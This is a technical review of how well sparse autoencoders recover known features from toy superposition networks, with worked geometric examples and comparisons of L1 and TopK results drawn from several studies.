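# Sparse autoencoders trained on the hidden layers of toy superposition models

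## What are superposition, toy networks and sparse autoencoders?

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and a single activation seldom corresponds to anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on those activations to rewrite each list as a sum of a few parts. They hope each part will match one feature, meaning one property of the input that the first network represents. Nobody has a full list of a language model's features, so nobody can check the autoencoder's results against it. With toy networks, researchers choose the features themselves, train a very small network to store them, and train a sparse autoencoder on that network's hidden layer. They can then test whether the autoencoder finds the chosen features from the hidden activations alone.

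Researchers have relied on this check from early on. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer language model. They looked for a single number to measure whether an autoencoder was working and found none that satisfied them. They said toy models with known features were crucial to their early progress.

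### The toy network

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) introduced the toy network that most of this work uses. Its input x is a list of n numbers, each of which is one feature. Feature i is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The features are independent. With 100 features and S = 0.95, about five are active (nonzero) on a typical input.

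The network has to pass these n numbers through a hidden layer of only m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild them:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(W^T h + b)

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, and b is a list of n constants called biases. Each column W_i of the matrix W is a direction in the hidden layer, and the hidden activation h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. The network reconstructs feature i by taking the dot product of h with W_i, adding the bias b_i and applying ReLU.

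Training adjusts W and b to reduce a weighted squared error, summed over inputs and features:

L = Σ I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

The weight I_i is the importance of feature i. McDougall (2024), in *intro to superposition and sparse autoencoders colab*, describes it as how much a feature reduces the loss when it is present, which is separate from how often it is present.

The n-by-n table W^T W fully describes the geometry of the columns of W. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the columns, which give how strongly each feature comes back to its own output. The off-diagonal entries are the dot products W_i · W_j, which measure interference. If feature j is active with value 1, it shifts the reading for feature i by W_i · W_j. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles, so a network that represents more than m features must have some interference. The survey *Feature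 Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the classical lower bound. For n columns of length one, the squared off-diagonal entries add up to at least n(n − m)/m.

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Shi and colleagues also require that some decoder can recover each feature to a stated accuracy. They distinguish superposition from cases where a rotation mixes features across neurons. If two features at right angles are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both, but the features' directions still don't overlap and another rotation undoes the mixing.

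The ReLU makes superposition worthwhile. Elhage and colleagues found that without it, the network stores only the m most important features, much as principal component analysis would. Their explanation groups inputs by how many features are active. When S is close to 1, almost every non-empty input has exactly one active feature, so the loss on such inputs dominates. On these inputs, a negative off-diagonal entry adds no loss, because it pushes the reading of an absent feature below zero and the ReLU returns it to zero. Positive interference does add to the loss, though a negative bias can cancel it when it is small. Training therefore favours arrangements whose overlaps are negative.

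### What training produces

The simplest such arrangement puts two features on one line. Let W = [1, −1], so that h = x_1 − x_2. A positive h means feature 1 and a negative h means feature 2, and the ReLU readout gets both right as long as they are never active together. Shi and colleagues calculate the expected squared error for features that are either 0 or 1, each active with probability p = 1 − S. The error is p if the network stores only one feature and 2p² if it stores both, since it then errs only when both are active and cancel. At p = 0.05, storing both reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005. A linear readout of the same line never explains more than half the variance of either feature, however sparse the features are.

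This arrangement, an antipodal pair, is one of several that appear as sparsity rises. Elhage and colleagues show the sequence for five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. With dense inputs, the network gives the two most important features their own dimensions, at right angles, and drops the other three, leaving their columns near zero. At 80% sparsity, the four most important features form two antipodal pairs and the fifth is still missing. At 90%, the network represents all five as the corners of a pentagon.

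To describe larger networks, where nobody can look at the picture, they define a dimensionality for each feature:

D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length one. The numerator measures how fully the network represents the feature, and the denominator roughly counts how many features share its direction. The value is 1 for a feature with its own dimension, ½ for each feature in an antipodal pair, ⅔ in a triangle, ⅖ in a pentagon and 0 for a dropped feature. In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, the values clustered at these fractions and a few others, including ¾ for a tetrahedron. The network had in effect split its hidden layer into separate blocks at right angles, each containing features arranged in a small polygon or solid.

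Elhage and colleagues suspected that these tidy shapes were partly peculiar to their model. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) trained larger networks on interchangeable features, with separate input and output matrices. In a network with 512 features, each active 4.5% of the time, the diagonal entries of the combined matrix were all near 1.29 and the biases near −0.18. The off-diagonal entries looked like noise around zero. As the number of features grows, the interference on any one output becomes a sum of many small contributions and approaches a bell curve, and only its overall size affects the loss. Large networks of this kind may therefore have only statistical regularities, without the geometric shapes found in small ones.

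A toy network can also drop features when some matter less than others. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a network with 32 features, 8 hidden dimensions, sparsity S = 0.95 and importances falling as 0.9^i. The weight columns for the ten least important features shrank to nearly zero, while the network represented the other 22 features well. An autoencoder trained on that hidden layer has only 22 features to find, so it should be scored out of 22 rather than 32.

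Bal also reports an arrangement called "diffuse sharing" in a network that packs 160 features into 20 dimensions at S = 0.99. Every column is long (squared length about 1.40), but D_i is only 0.08, below the 20/160 = 0.125 that each feature would have if all of them shared the space evenly. Much of this gap comes from Bal's formula for D_i, which doesn't rescale W_i to length one. Multiplying by 1.40 corrects for this and gives about 0.11. Without the rescaling, a column of almost zero length can also score 1, so Bal's counts of "dedicated" features should be treated with caution. At S = 0, they include all 160 features, although the layer has room for only 20. The correction doesn't affect the split between 22 stored and 10 dropped features, which is based on column lengths.

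### The pentagon, worked through

Five unit vectors spaced evenly around a circle are 72 degrees apart. Neighbouring vectors have a dot product of cos 72° = 0.31, and vectors two steps apart have a dot product of cos 144° = −0.81. Suppose these vectors are the columns of the network's weight matrix, each representing one feature, and there is no bias. If feature 1 has value 1 and the other four are zero, the five outputs before the ReLU are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. The ReLU sets the two negative outputs to zero, but the outputs for the two neighbouring features stay at 0.31 even though those features are absent.

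A bias of −0.31 on every output would reduce the neighbours' outputs to zero, but it would also lower the active feature's output from 1 to 0.69. The network can compensate by lengthening its columns. If each column has squared length s and each output has bias b, the active feature's output is 1 when s + b = 1, and its neighbours' outputs are zero when 0.31s + b = 0. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.69s = 1, so s ≈ 1.45 and b ≈ −0.45.

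| Feature | Unit columns, no bias | After ReLU | Squared length 1.45, bias −0.45 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (active, value 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 and 5 (neighbours) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 and 4 (two steps away) | −0.81 | 0.00 | −1.62 | 0.00 |

The repair is exact only for an input of 1. An input of 0.5 comes out as 0.28, and anything below 0.31 comes out as zero. Since inputs range from 0 to 1, a bias somewhat weaker than −0.45 gives a lower average error, even though it lets a little of the positive leak through. The numbers from Cowsik and colleagues reflect this compromise. With a diagonal of 1.29 and a bias of −0.18, and ignoring interference, an input of 1 comes out as 1.11 and an input of 0.3 as 0.21.

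Inputs with two active features are harder to decode. If we number the corners in order around the circle, W_1 + W_3 points exactly along W_2, with 0.62 of its length. Features 1 and 3 at full strength therefore produce the same hidden activation as feature 2 alone at 0.62, and no decoder can determine from h which input produced it. The code works because such inputs are rare. At S = 0.95, about one non-empty input in ten has more than one of the five features active.

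### The sparse autoencoder

The autoencoder receives h and knows nothing of x, W or n. In the form that Bricken and colleagues use, it computes

f = ReLU(W_e (h − b_d) + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

and training minimises the average of

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ_j f_j

Each entry f_j is a latent, and there are usually many more latents than dimensions in h. Row j of W_e is the latent's encoder direction, which together with the bias b_e determines how strongly the latent fires. Column j of W_d is its decoder direction, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction ĥ when it fires. The two directions are separate parameters here, but some researchers tie them, forcing them to be the same for each latent. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) does this to preserve the idea that a feature is one direction, even though it may worsen reconstruction.

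The second term of the loss, the L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the activations, and it makes the code sparse. An autoencoder could halve this penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction. To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues fix the length of each decoder direction at one.

As a side effect, the penalty makes every active latent fire too weakly, including the correct ones. If a single latent is active, its decoder direction is exactly right, and a strength of a would reconstruct h perfectly, then the loss at strength f is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. Bal measured this shrinkage on the toy network with 32 features by fixing which latents were active on each input and re-optimising only their strengths. In an L1 autoencoder with about four active latents per input, the strengths rose by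 22.5% on average and the reconstruction error fell by 91%.

TopK selection avoids the bias. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, who worked at OpenAI, drop the penalty and let the encoder keep only its k largest values:

f = TopK(W_e (h − b_d))

The loss is then the reconstruction error alone. The number k fixes L0, the count of active latents on an input, whereas with an L1 penalty the experimenter has to try different values of λ to reach a desired L0. In Bal's test, the average strength of the TopK latents changed by only −0.05%. The drawback is that a TopK autoencoder allows the same number of active latents for an input with one active feature as for an input with six.

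Both kinds develop dead latents, which stop firing and then get no training signal that could revive them. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset these latents to point at inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, a method known as resampling. McDougall's exercises use resampling on toy networks that store five features, and every copy of the autoencoder ends up representing all five.

### Why sparsity should favour the true directions

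Good reconstruction alone would not identify the true features. The activations of the pentagon network lie in a plane, and four latents pointing right, left, up and down can reconstruct any point in a plane perfectly. However, this dictionary often needs a larger sum of latent activations, which an L1 penalty discourages. When decoder directions have length one, the latent activations in any exact reconstruction must add up to at least the length of h, by the triangle inequality, and they reach that minimum only if every active latent points the same way as h. An input with a single active feature produces an h that lies along that feature's column, so a latent on that column achieves the minimum. If one corner of the pentagon points right, the four compass directions need a sum between 26% and 40% larger for each of the other four corners. With TopK and k = 1, only one latent can be active,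 so only a latent on the feature's column can reconstruct h without error.

This reasoning covers inputs with one active feature, and it weakens when inputs with several active features are common. When two neighbouring corners of the pentagon are active together, with unit columns and values of 1, two latents on the true directions give a penalty of 2. One latent pointing between them reconstructs the sum just as well, and its penalty is only 1.62. Whether training produces such a latent depends on how often the pair occurs and how many spare latents there are.

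In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem for the one-feature case. They study an autoencoder with tied weights, no biases and no L1 penalty, and assume that no two columns of W have a positive overlap. As S approaches 1, the true directions are an optimal solution, and if there are as many latents as features, they are the only one, apart from the order of the latents. They also show by example that the same solution can give wrong values for denser inputs. If the two features in an antipodal pair have values of 1.0 and 0.8, the hidden layer retains only the difference, and the latents output 0.2 and 0. The theorem does not cover some standard toy geometries, such as the pentagon, whose neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31.

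Older work on sparse coding sets similar conditions. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a sparse code can be recovered uniquely only if the dictionary meets some condition such as low mutual coherence. Mutual coherence is the largest absolute overlap between any two directions, and in a pentagon it is 0.81, which is high. The paper also suggests that an encoder made of a single linear map and a simple nonlinearity may be too weak to compute the best sparse code, even with the right dictionary. Bricken and colleagues chose this weak encoder partly on purpose, because they worried that a stronger method might extract features that the network's own layers, built from much the same parts as the encoder, could not recover.

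The number of latents also matters. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by scattering latents densely through the space, without finding any structure. In two dimensions, 36 latents spaced ten degrees apart around the circle can reconstruct any activation to within 9% of its length with only one latent active. Low error and high sparsity therefore do not prove that an autoencoder has found the features, which is why it is worth comparing its latents with the known columns.

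### Scoring a match

Cui and colleagues set a strict standard for that comparison. Full recovery, for them, means that the latents reproduce the values of the true features on the input, once one has put them in the right order and allowed spare latents to stay at zero. Experimenters usually settle for less and compare directions. For each true feature they compute the cosine similarity between its column W_i and every decoder direction d_j,

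cos(W_i, d_j) = (W_i · d_j) / (|W_i| |d_j|)

and keep the highest value. A cosine of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they stand at right angles. Bal ignores the sign, so that a latent pointing the opposite way also counts as a match, and treats a feature as recovered if its best score is at least 0.90.

Such a score is easier to reach by chance in a space with fewer dimensions. A cosine of 0.90 allows an angle of up to 26 degrees. In a plane, a random line has a 29% chance of matching a given feature this closely, and with eight random latents, at least one will match in 93% of cases. In eight dimensions, the chance for a single random direction falls to about one in a thousand, but Bal's autoencoders have 128 latents, and that many random directions would still match about one feature in nine. A recovery rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rate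 that untrained directions would reach. Chance matches are most common in the very small networks that are easiest to draw.

Cosine matching also checks only the decoder direction, which determines what a latent contributes when it fires. It ignores the encoder direction, the bias and the ReLU or TopK step, which determine when the latent fires. If a latent has a decoder direction exactly along W_1 but an encoder bias of −10, it matches feature 1 perfectly and never switches on. A perfect match can also fire for the wrong features. In the pentagon, a latent whose encoder direction also lies along W_1, with no bias, fires for feature 1 and fires at about a third of that strength for features 2 and 5, for the same reason that the toy network's own readout leaked.

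Bal therefore measures firing separately. The fired fraction is the share of inputs containing a feature on which the matched latent has a nonzero activation. Here each input contains only that feature, and the measurement requires one pass through the encoder. Shi and colleagues similarly distinguish identifying a feature's direction from being able to read its value, and warn that evidence for one does not establish the other. A claim that an autoencoder has recovered a feature can mean that some decoder direction lies along the true column, or that some latent fires when the feature is present and not when it is absent, and the two need separate measurements.

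## Do the decoder directions match the true features?

When features occur independently, decoder directions can match the true columns almost perfectly, provided the autoencoder uses only a few latents at a time. An autoencoder that uses many more latents than there are active features reconstructs the hidden layer better, but its decoder directions may be no closer to the true columns than random directions are.

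### Five features in a plane

The smallest test is a teaching exercise, McDougall's *intro to superposition and sparse autoencoders colab*, in which students train the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues and then train sparse autoencoders on the hidden layers. The network stores five equally important features as a pentagon in two dimensions. Students train several copies of the autoencoder side by side.

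Minimizing the loss does not reliably produce a latent for every feature, largely because of where the latents start. Suppose there are five feature directions and five latents with random initial directions. The chance that each latent starts nearest to a different feature direction is 5!/5⁵, or about 4%. On average, 1.6 of the five features start without a latent of their own.

Two latents that start near the same column both fire for that feature and jointly reconstruct it. The L1 penalty pushes both activations down. The latent that points further from the column contributes less to the reconstruction for the same penalty, so its activation tends to shrink to zero. A latent whose activation is zero on every input is dead. Some other feature then has no latent. The latents for its two neighbours in the pentagon can still reconstruct it exactly if each fires at 1.62 times the feature's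 strength, but the penalty is then 3.24 times what it would be with a latent on the feature's own column.

Resampling fixes this by resetting the dead latent to point at an input that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. Most of those inputs contain the missing feature, and at high sparsity they seldom contain anything else. An input with only the missing feature lies exactly along the missing column, so the reset latent starts with the right direction. In McDougall's animation of the training runs, every copy ends up representing all five features. McDougall revised the resampling methods after first publishing the exercises and calls the new ones significantly improved, so the result depends partly on the resampling procedure as well as on the loss.

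This is an easy case. The reset points the latent in nearly the right direction, which works only because most inputs contain a single feature. Chance matches are also common in two dimensions. At a cosine threshold of 0.90, five latents in random directions would match about four in five features. The exercise shows that an autoencoder can learn the true feature directions, but it doesn't show much about how often one would do so in a larger space.

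### Thirty-two features in eight dimensions

Bal ran a harder test on the network with 32 features, 8 hidden dimensions and S = 0.95, which keeps 22 features and drops 10. Among inputs with at least one kept feature active, 45% have two or more, so a latent reset to a badly reconstructed input would often start out pointing at a combination of features. Instead of resetting latents in the TopK autoencoders, Bal kept them from going permanently inactive with a simplified version of a method from Gao and colleagues. It adds a loss term that trains any latent that has been inactive for a while to reconstruct the error left by the others.

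Every autoencoder had 128 latents, almost six for each kept feature. Bal trained three copies at each setting, each with a different random seed. The table gives averages over the three copies, and the standard deviation for the share of features recovered at a cosine of 0.90.

| Method | Setting | Active latents (L0) | Reconstruction loss | Share of the 22 kept features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
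| L1 | λ = 0.003 | 14.68 | 0.00309 | 0.15 ± 0.06 |
| L1 | λ = 0.01 | 10.69 | 0.00334 | 0.23 ± 0.10 |
| L1 | λ = 0.03 | 7.90 | 0.00515 | 0.27 ± 0.07 |
| L1 | λ = 0.1 | 4.42 | 0.01427 | 0.77 ± 0.11 |
| TopK | k = 13 | 12.92 | 0.00031 | 0.11 ± 0.06 |
| TopK | k = 9 | 8.99 | 0.00060 | 0.23 ± 0.07 |
| TopK | k = 6 | 6.00 | 0.00166 | 0.53 ± 0.13 |
| TopK | k = 4 | 4.00 | 0.01064 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

With k = 4, the TopK autoencoder recovered all 22 kept features with every seed. The L1 autoencoder with about the same number of active latents recovered 17 of them on average. Both methods did worse when more latents were active. At k = 13, the TopK autoencoder's reconstruction loss was 34 times lower than at k = 4, but it recovered only two or three features on average, which is no better than chance. The L1 autoencoder with the weakest penalty did hardly any better.

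The losses are easier to judge relative to the average squared length of h, which is roughly 22 × 0.05 × ⅓ = 0.37 if the 22 columns have length about one. The k = 4 autoencoder leaves about 3% of this unexplained, and the k = 13 autoencoder less than 0.1%. Someone who saw only the hidden layer and didn't know the true features would therefore have good reason to prefer k = 13.

Bal concludes that TopK beats L1 at every L0 tested, which is true of reconstruction, but the table shows a clear advantage for TopK in recovery only around four active latents. With eight to eleven active, both methods recover about a quarter of the features, and above twelve neither recovers many.

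Bal's "recovery precision" is closer to recall. It is the share of true features that have a matching latent, and it does not penalise latents that match nothing. The score is a perfect 1.00 at k = 4, but it gives no information about more than 100 of the 128 latents. Some may be dead, some may be near-copies of a true direction, and some may point at combinations of features, but none of these would lower the score.

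### Why better reconstruction goes with worse recovery

On average, 22 × 0.05 = 1.1 of the kept features are active per input. About 32% of inputs have none, 37% have one, and 0.4% have more than four. An autoencoder with the true columns as its dictionary would therefore almost never need more than four latents. With k = 13, about twelve of the active latents on a typical input correspond to no active feature, and training adjusts them in whatever way lowers the error.

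With extra latents, an autoencoder can reconstruct the hidden vector h exactly even when no decoder direction matches the true feature. Suppose feature 1 is active alone with value a, and its column W_1 has length one. A single latent along W_1 reconstructs h exactly at strength a. Two latents in the same plane, 30 degrees to either side of W_1, also reconstruct it exactly if each fires at 0.58a. Both have a cosine of 0.87 with W_1, so neither counts as a match. A TopK autoencoder can use the pair only if k is at least 2. Its loss is then zero with either solution, so its training objective does not favour the true direction on this input.

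An L1 penalty does favour it, because the pair's strengths add up to 1.15a instead of a. How much that matters depends on λ. For a = 0.5, the pair increases the penalty by 0.0077 at λ = 0.1, more than half the average reconstruction loss at that setting. At λ = 0.003 the increase is 0.0002, less than a tenth of the reconstruction loss, and a slightly better fit can easily outweigh it. This agrees with the L1 rows of the table, where recovery rises with λ.

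The hidden layer has eight dimensions, so any activation is a positive combination of at most eight latent directions, as long as the dictionary has directions pointing all around the space. Autoencoders with k = 9 or k = 13 can use more than eight latents per input, so in principle they could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a dictionary unrelated to the features, if the encoder chose the right latents. At k = 4, the latents active on any one input span at most four dimensions, so reconstruction depends heavily on which directions the dictionary contains.

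This explains why the true directions lose their advantage, but an autoencoder with k = 13 could still keep them. It probably moves away from them because it uses nearly all of its 13 slots. Bal's encoder can leave a slot empty when the value would be negative, but the average L0 at k = 13 is 12.92. An input with one active feature activates about thirteen latents, whose vectors have to add up to a single column. Training then improves the directions as a group, without favoring a latent that lies exactly along the column. Bal similarly attributes the problem to more active latents causing more interference for each match. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) connects a wrongly set L0 to wrong directions in toy data with correlated features, but the problem also appears in Bal's results, where there is no correlation.

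The k = 4 autoencoder also activates four latents on every input (its L0 is 4.00), including the one-third of inputs where no kept feature is active and h is close to zero. At least some of that firing is spurious, even though every kept feature has a well-matched decoder direction. Bal later ablated and steered the matched latents and found that two of the 22 never fire for the feature they matched.

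### A rerun that changed the result

Bal later retrained the two TopK autoencoders with k = 4 and k = 13, one copy of each, in the same configuration but with single-threaded arithmetic and fixed seeds so that others could reproduce the run exactly. The k = 4 autoencoder again recovered all 22 kept features. The k = 13 autoencoder recovered 18 of 22, a share of 0.82, compared with an average of 0.11 earlier.

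The difference is about twelve times the standard deviation that Bal measured across seeds, so variation between seeds is a poor explanation. Bal says that the new pipeline converges to different weights, and that the exact counts changed but the qualitative finding did not. Some latents still match a feature but never fire for it, though the claim that k = 13 destroys recovery no longer holds in its original form.

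According to the arithmetic above, a large k removes the need for the true directions, but a particular training run may still end up near them. The result at k = 4 is therefore firmer than those at larger k, since it held with all three original seeds and again in the rerun. The decline at larger L0 appears in both the L1 and the TopK rows, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one setting. But all of those rows come from the original pipeline, and the one setting that Bal repeated at large L0 gave a very different number. More seeds at k = 6, 9 and 13 under the new pipeline would show how much of the decline is real.

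### Does shrinkage explain the gap between L1 and TopK?

The L1 penalty makes latents fire too weakly, and this shrinkage might also explain why L1 misses five features that TopK recovers at an L0 of about four. Following a procedure from Gao and colleagues, Bal tested for shrinkage by refitting the strengths of the active latents on 5,000 held-out activations, while keeping the choice of latents and the decoder directions fixed.

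| Autoencoder | L0 | Average change in strength | Reduction in reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.23 | +22.5% | 91.2% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.00 | −0.05% | 64.8% |

The TopK error fell by almost two thirds even though the strengths did not change on average. The TopK encoder therefore makes errors in individual strengths, but it overestimates them about as much as it underestimates them.

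Shrinkage accounts for most of the L1 autoencoder's reconstruction error, but it doesn't explain the missing features. A latent that fires at 80% of the right strength still has the same decoder direction, so its cosine similarity to the true feature doesn't change. If correcting the strengths reduced the average losses in the earlier table by the same proportions, the L1 loss would fall from 0.0143 to about 0.0013, and the TopK loss from 0.0106 to about 0.0037. The L1 autoencoder would then reconstruct better than TopK while still having fewer true directions in its dictionary.

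A more likely cause of the missing features is that the penalty favors merged latents when features with overlapping columns are active together. Three inputs in ten have two or more kept features active, and a dictionary of 128 latents has more than enough to give some to common pairs. Bal did not check whether the unmatched features had been merged this way, but inspecting the decoder directions nearest to the roughly five missing columns would show whether they had.

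### Comparing values instead of directions

A different check is whether a latent's activation follows the value of a true feature across inputs. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) ran this check in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* before studying how similar two networks are. Their toy networks store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 hidden neurons. Each feature is active on 10% of inputs, and the most important feature has about nine times the weight of the least important. They trained TopK autoencoders with 64 latents, one for each feature, on 80% of about ten million inputs and kept the rest for testing.

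For each feature, Longon and colleagues found the hidden neuron and the autoencoder latent whose activations correlated best with the feature's true values on the test inputs. Averaged over features, the best latent correlated more strongly than the best neuron in every network, and the gap widened as the networks grew and stored more of the features. The researchers conclude that the autoencoders mostly recover the original values of the features that the network represents.

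This evidence complements Bal's because a correlation with true values tests the encoder and the selection step together, so a latent that never fires could not pass. One weakness is that the comparison takes the best of 64 latents for each feature but the best of as few as 8 neurons, and the larger pool will tend to produce a better match even without any learning. Longon and colleagues guarded against this in their later measurements by including randomly initialised autoencoders of the same shape, but they did not include them in the comparison with true values.

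Those later measurements support the conclusion indirectly. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of toy networks from different random starts and found that the two networks arranged the same features differently across their neurons, so hardly any neuron had a close counterpart in the other network. If autoencoders recover the true features from both networks, their latents should match even though the neurons do not. In networks with 16 and 32 neurons, the matching score rose sharply when latents replaced neurons. It approached the maximum of 1 with 32 neurons, where both networks stored nearly all 64 features. With 8 neurons the score fell, possibly because the two networks had kept different features. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, later regained most of the lost similarity for random projections and trained encoders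 by comparing latents instead of neurons.

The architecture differs from Bal's in a way that affects what "the true direction" means. Longon and colleagues apply the ReLU to the hidden layer, where Bal applies it to the output:

hidden activation = ReLU(Wx)

output = W^T ReLU(Wx) + b

If the hidden layer has a ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero, a feature active on its own produces only the positive part of its column W_i. The hidden layer therefore cannot store two features in opposite directions along the same line. When several features are active, the hidden activation is also no longer the sum of their columns. Cosine similarity with W_i would be the wrong test for such a network, and comparing values avoids the problem.

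### Features that the network dropped

No autoencoder can recover a feature that the toy network has dropped. If column W_i is zero, changing x_i does not change h, so nothing computed from h can depend on that feature. Accordingly, Longon and colleagues found that correlations with both neurons and latents go to zero for unrepresented features.

The share recovered therefore depends on which features one counts. Even a perfect autoencoder would reach only 0.69 if scored against all 32 inputs of Bal's network. The choice matters most when comparing networks. If a study varied sparsity or the number of hidden dimensions and always divided by the full number of inputs, it would mix up changes in how well the autoencoder recovers features with changes in how many features the network stores.

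Dropped features can also raise a score. Cosine similarity divides by the length of the column, so a column that is nearly zero still has a direction, and some latent may lie close to it by chance. In Bal's rerun, 24 of the 32 features passed the 0.90 threshold at k = 4 and 21 passed at k = 13. Of these, 22 and 18 were kept features, so two and three of the ten dropped features also passed. About one random direction in ten would pass, so these are probably chance matches, though the number at k = 13 is a little high. Scoring all 32 features would give 0.75 and 0.66, and the gap between the two autoencoders would shrink from 18 percentage points to 9.

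Column lengths should determine which features to count, but this requires a cut-off. In Bal's network the choice is easy because the lengths fall into two groups. Longon and colleagues counted a feature as represented by both networks of a pair if the product of its two column lengths was at least 1, a threshold they describe as somewhat arbitrary. Where importances decline smoothly and some columns are half-length, a single fraction of features recovered is not enough, and readers need to see each feature's recovery next to its column length.

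For a real network, nobody can read the number of stored features off the weights. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* tests whether an autoencoder can at least estimate it. The method takes each latent's share p_i of the total activation over many inputs and computes

F = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

which equals the number of latents if all of them have equal shares, and is lower if a few dominate. Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy networks with 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, at sparsities from 0.001 to 0.999, and gave each an L1 autoencoder with 40 latents. The importances fell as 0.7^i in all of them, and the effective number of features depended on the sparsity. The estimates correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed from the networks' own weights. Very strong penalties and very large dictionaries weakened the agreement, the latter because an autoencoder with many spare latents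 can split one feature among several.

A correlation of this kind shows that the count rises and falls with the true amount of superposition, but the count itself could still be wrong. The correlation also does not test directions. Forty latents could give a good estimate of how many features a network stores even if few of the latents point along any of the network's columns.

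## Why do the encoder directions differ from the decoder directions?

A latent's encoder direction often differs from its feature's column, even when its decoder direction matches that column perfectly. The best decoder direction is the column itself, because that is what the feature contributes to the hidden layer. The encoder has to estimate the feature's strength from a hidden activation that other features also contribute to, so its best direction depends on where their columns lie.

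### Two features at 60 degrees

Take a hidden layer with two dimensions and two features, whose columns have length one and stand 60 degrees apart:

d_1 = (1, 0)

d_2 = (0.5, 0.87)

Suppose two features have unit directions d_1 and d_2 with a dot product of 0.5, and an autoencoder has learned both as its decoder directions. If the features have values a_1 and a_2, the hidden activation is h = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2. With tied weights and no bias, latent 1 computes d_1 · h = a_1 + 0.5a_2, so its estimate of feature 1 includes half the value of feature 2.

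An untied encoder can avoid this with w_1 = (1, −0.58). Its dot product with d_1 is 1 and its dot product with d_2 is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so w_1 · h equals a_1 whatever the value of feature 2. The corresponding encoder direction for the second latent is w_2 = (0, 1.15).

| Active features, each with value 1 | Tied: latent 1 | Tied: latent 2 | Untied: latent 1 | Untied: latent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
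| Feature 1 only | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Feature 2 only | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Both | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The tied readings also make the reconstruction wrong. When only feature 2 is active, the tied autoencoder returns (1, 0.87) instead of (0.5, 0.87). When both features are active, its reconstruction is 50% too long. The untied autoencoder makes no error in any of these cases.

The vector w_1 is perpendicular to d_2 and 30 degrees from d_1 (cosine 0.87). It is also slightly longer than d_1 (1.15), which offsets the response lost by tilting. The two encoder directions are 120 degrees apart, twice the angle between the decoder directions. Tilting the decoder direction in the same way would only worsen the reconstruction. If latent 1 added multiples of (0.87, −0.5) when feature 1 was active alone, even the best multiple would leave a quarter of the squared length of h unexplained.

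When an encoder cancels the interference from one other feature, the cosine between the encoder direction and its decoder direction d_1 equals the sine of the angle between the two features. At 90 degrees the cosine is 1, so the encoder and decoder directions are the same, and at 30 degrees it is 0.5. When the encoder has to cancel several features, its direction is the part of d_1 orthogonal to all of their columns, and the squared cosine is that part's share of d_1's squared length.

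Negative overlaps matter less because the ReLU sets negative readings to zero. If the two columns stood 120 degrees apart, tilting the encoder directions would help only when both features are active, since the tied latent is then 0.5 instead of 1. This is why the theorem of Cui and colleagues, which concerns very sparse features without positive overlaps, can hold with tied weights.

### More features than dimensions

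The 60-degree example has as many dimensions as features, so it has no superposition. In general, the dot product of w_1 must be 1 with its own column and 0 with every other column. If the other columns span the whole hidden layer, as they usually do in superposition, the only vector at right angles to all of them is the zero vector, which also gives 0 with w_1's own column.

The encoder w_1 = (1, −0.58) no longer isolates feature 1 if we add a third feature on the other side of d_1, at d_3 = (0.5, −0.87). It still doesn't respond to feature 2, but w_1 · d_3 = 1, so it responds to feature 3 as strongly as to feature 1. An encoder along d_1 would respond to features 2 and 3 with a strength of 0.5 each.

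No choice of encoder directions removes all the interference. If there is one latent per feature, and each responds to its own feature with strength 1, the n-by-n table of responses w_i · W_j has ones on its diagonal. The vectors lie in m dimensions, so the table has rank at most m. Its squared entries therefore add up to at least n²/m, and its squared off-diagonal entries to at least n(n − m)/m. Shi and colleagues give the same bound for the overlaps between columns of length one. Untying the weights can move interference from one pair of features to another, but it can't reduce the total squared interference below this bound.

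The nonlinearity reduces the interference that tilting the encoder directions can't remove. The two features in an antipodal pair lie on a single line in a one-dimensional space, so the encoder directions can't tilt away from that line. Shi and colleagues calculate that a ReLU readout still explains 95% of each feature's variance when the features are either 0 or 1 and each is active on 5% of inputs.

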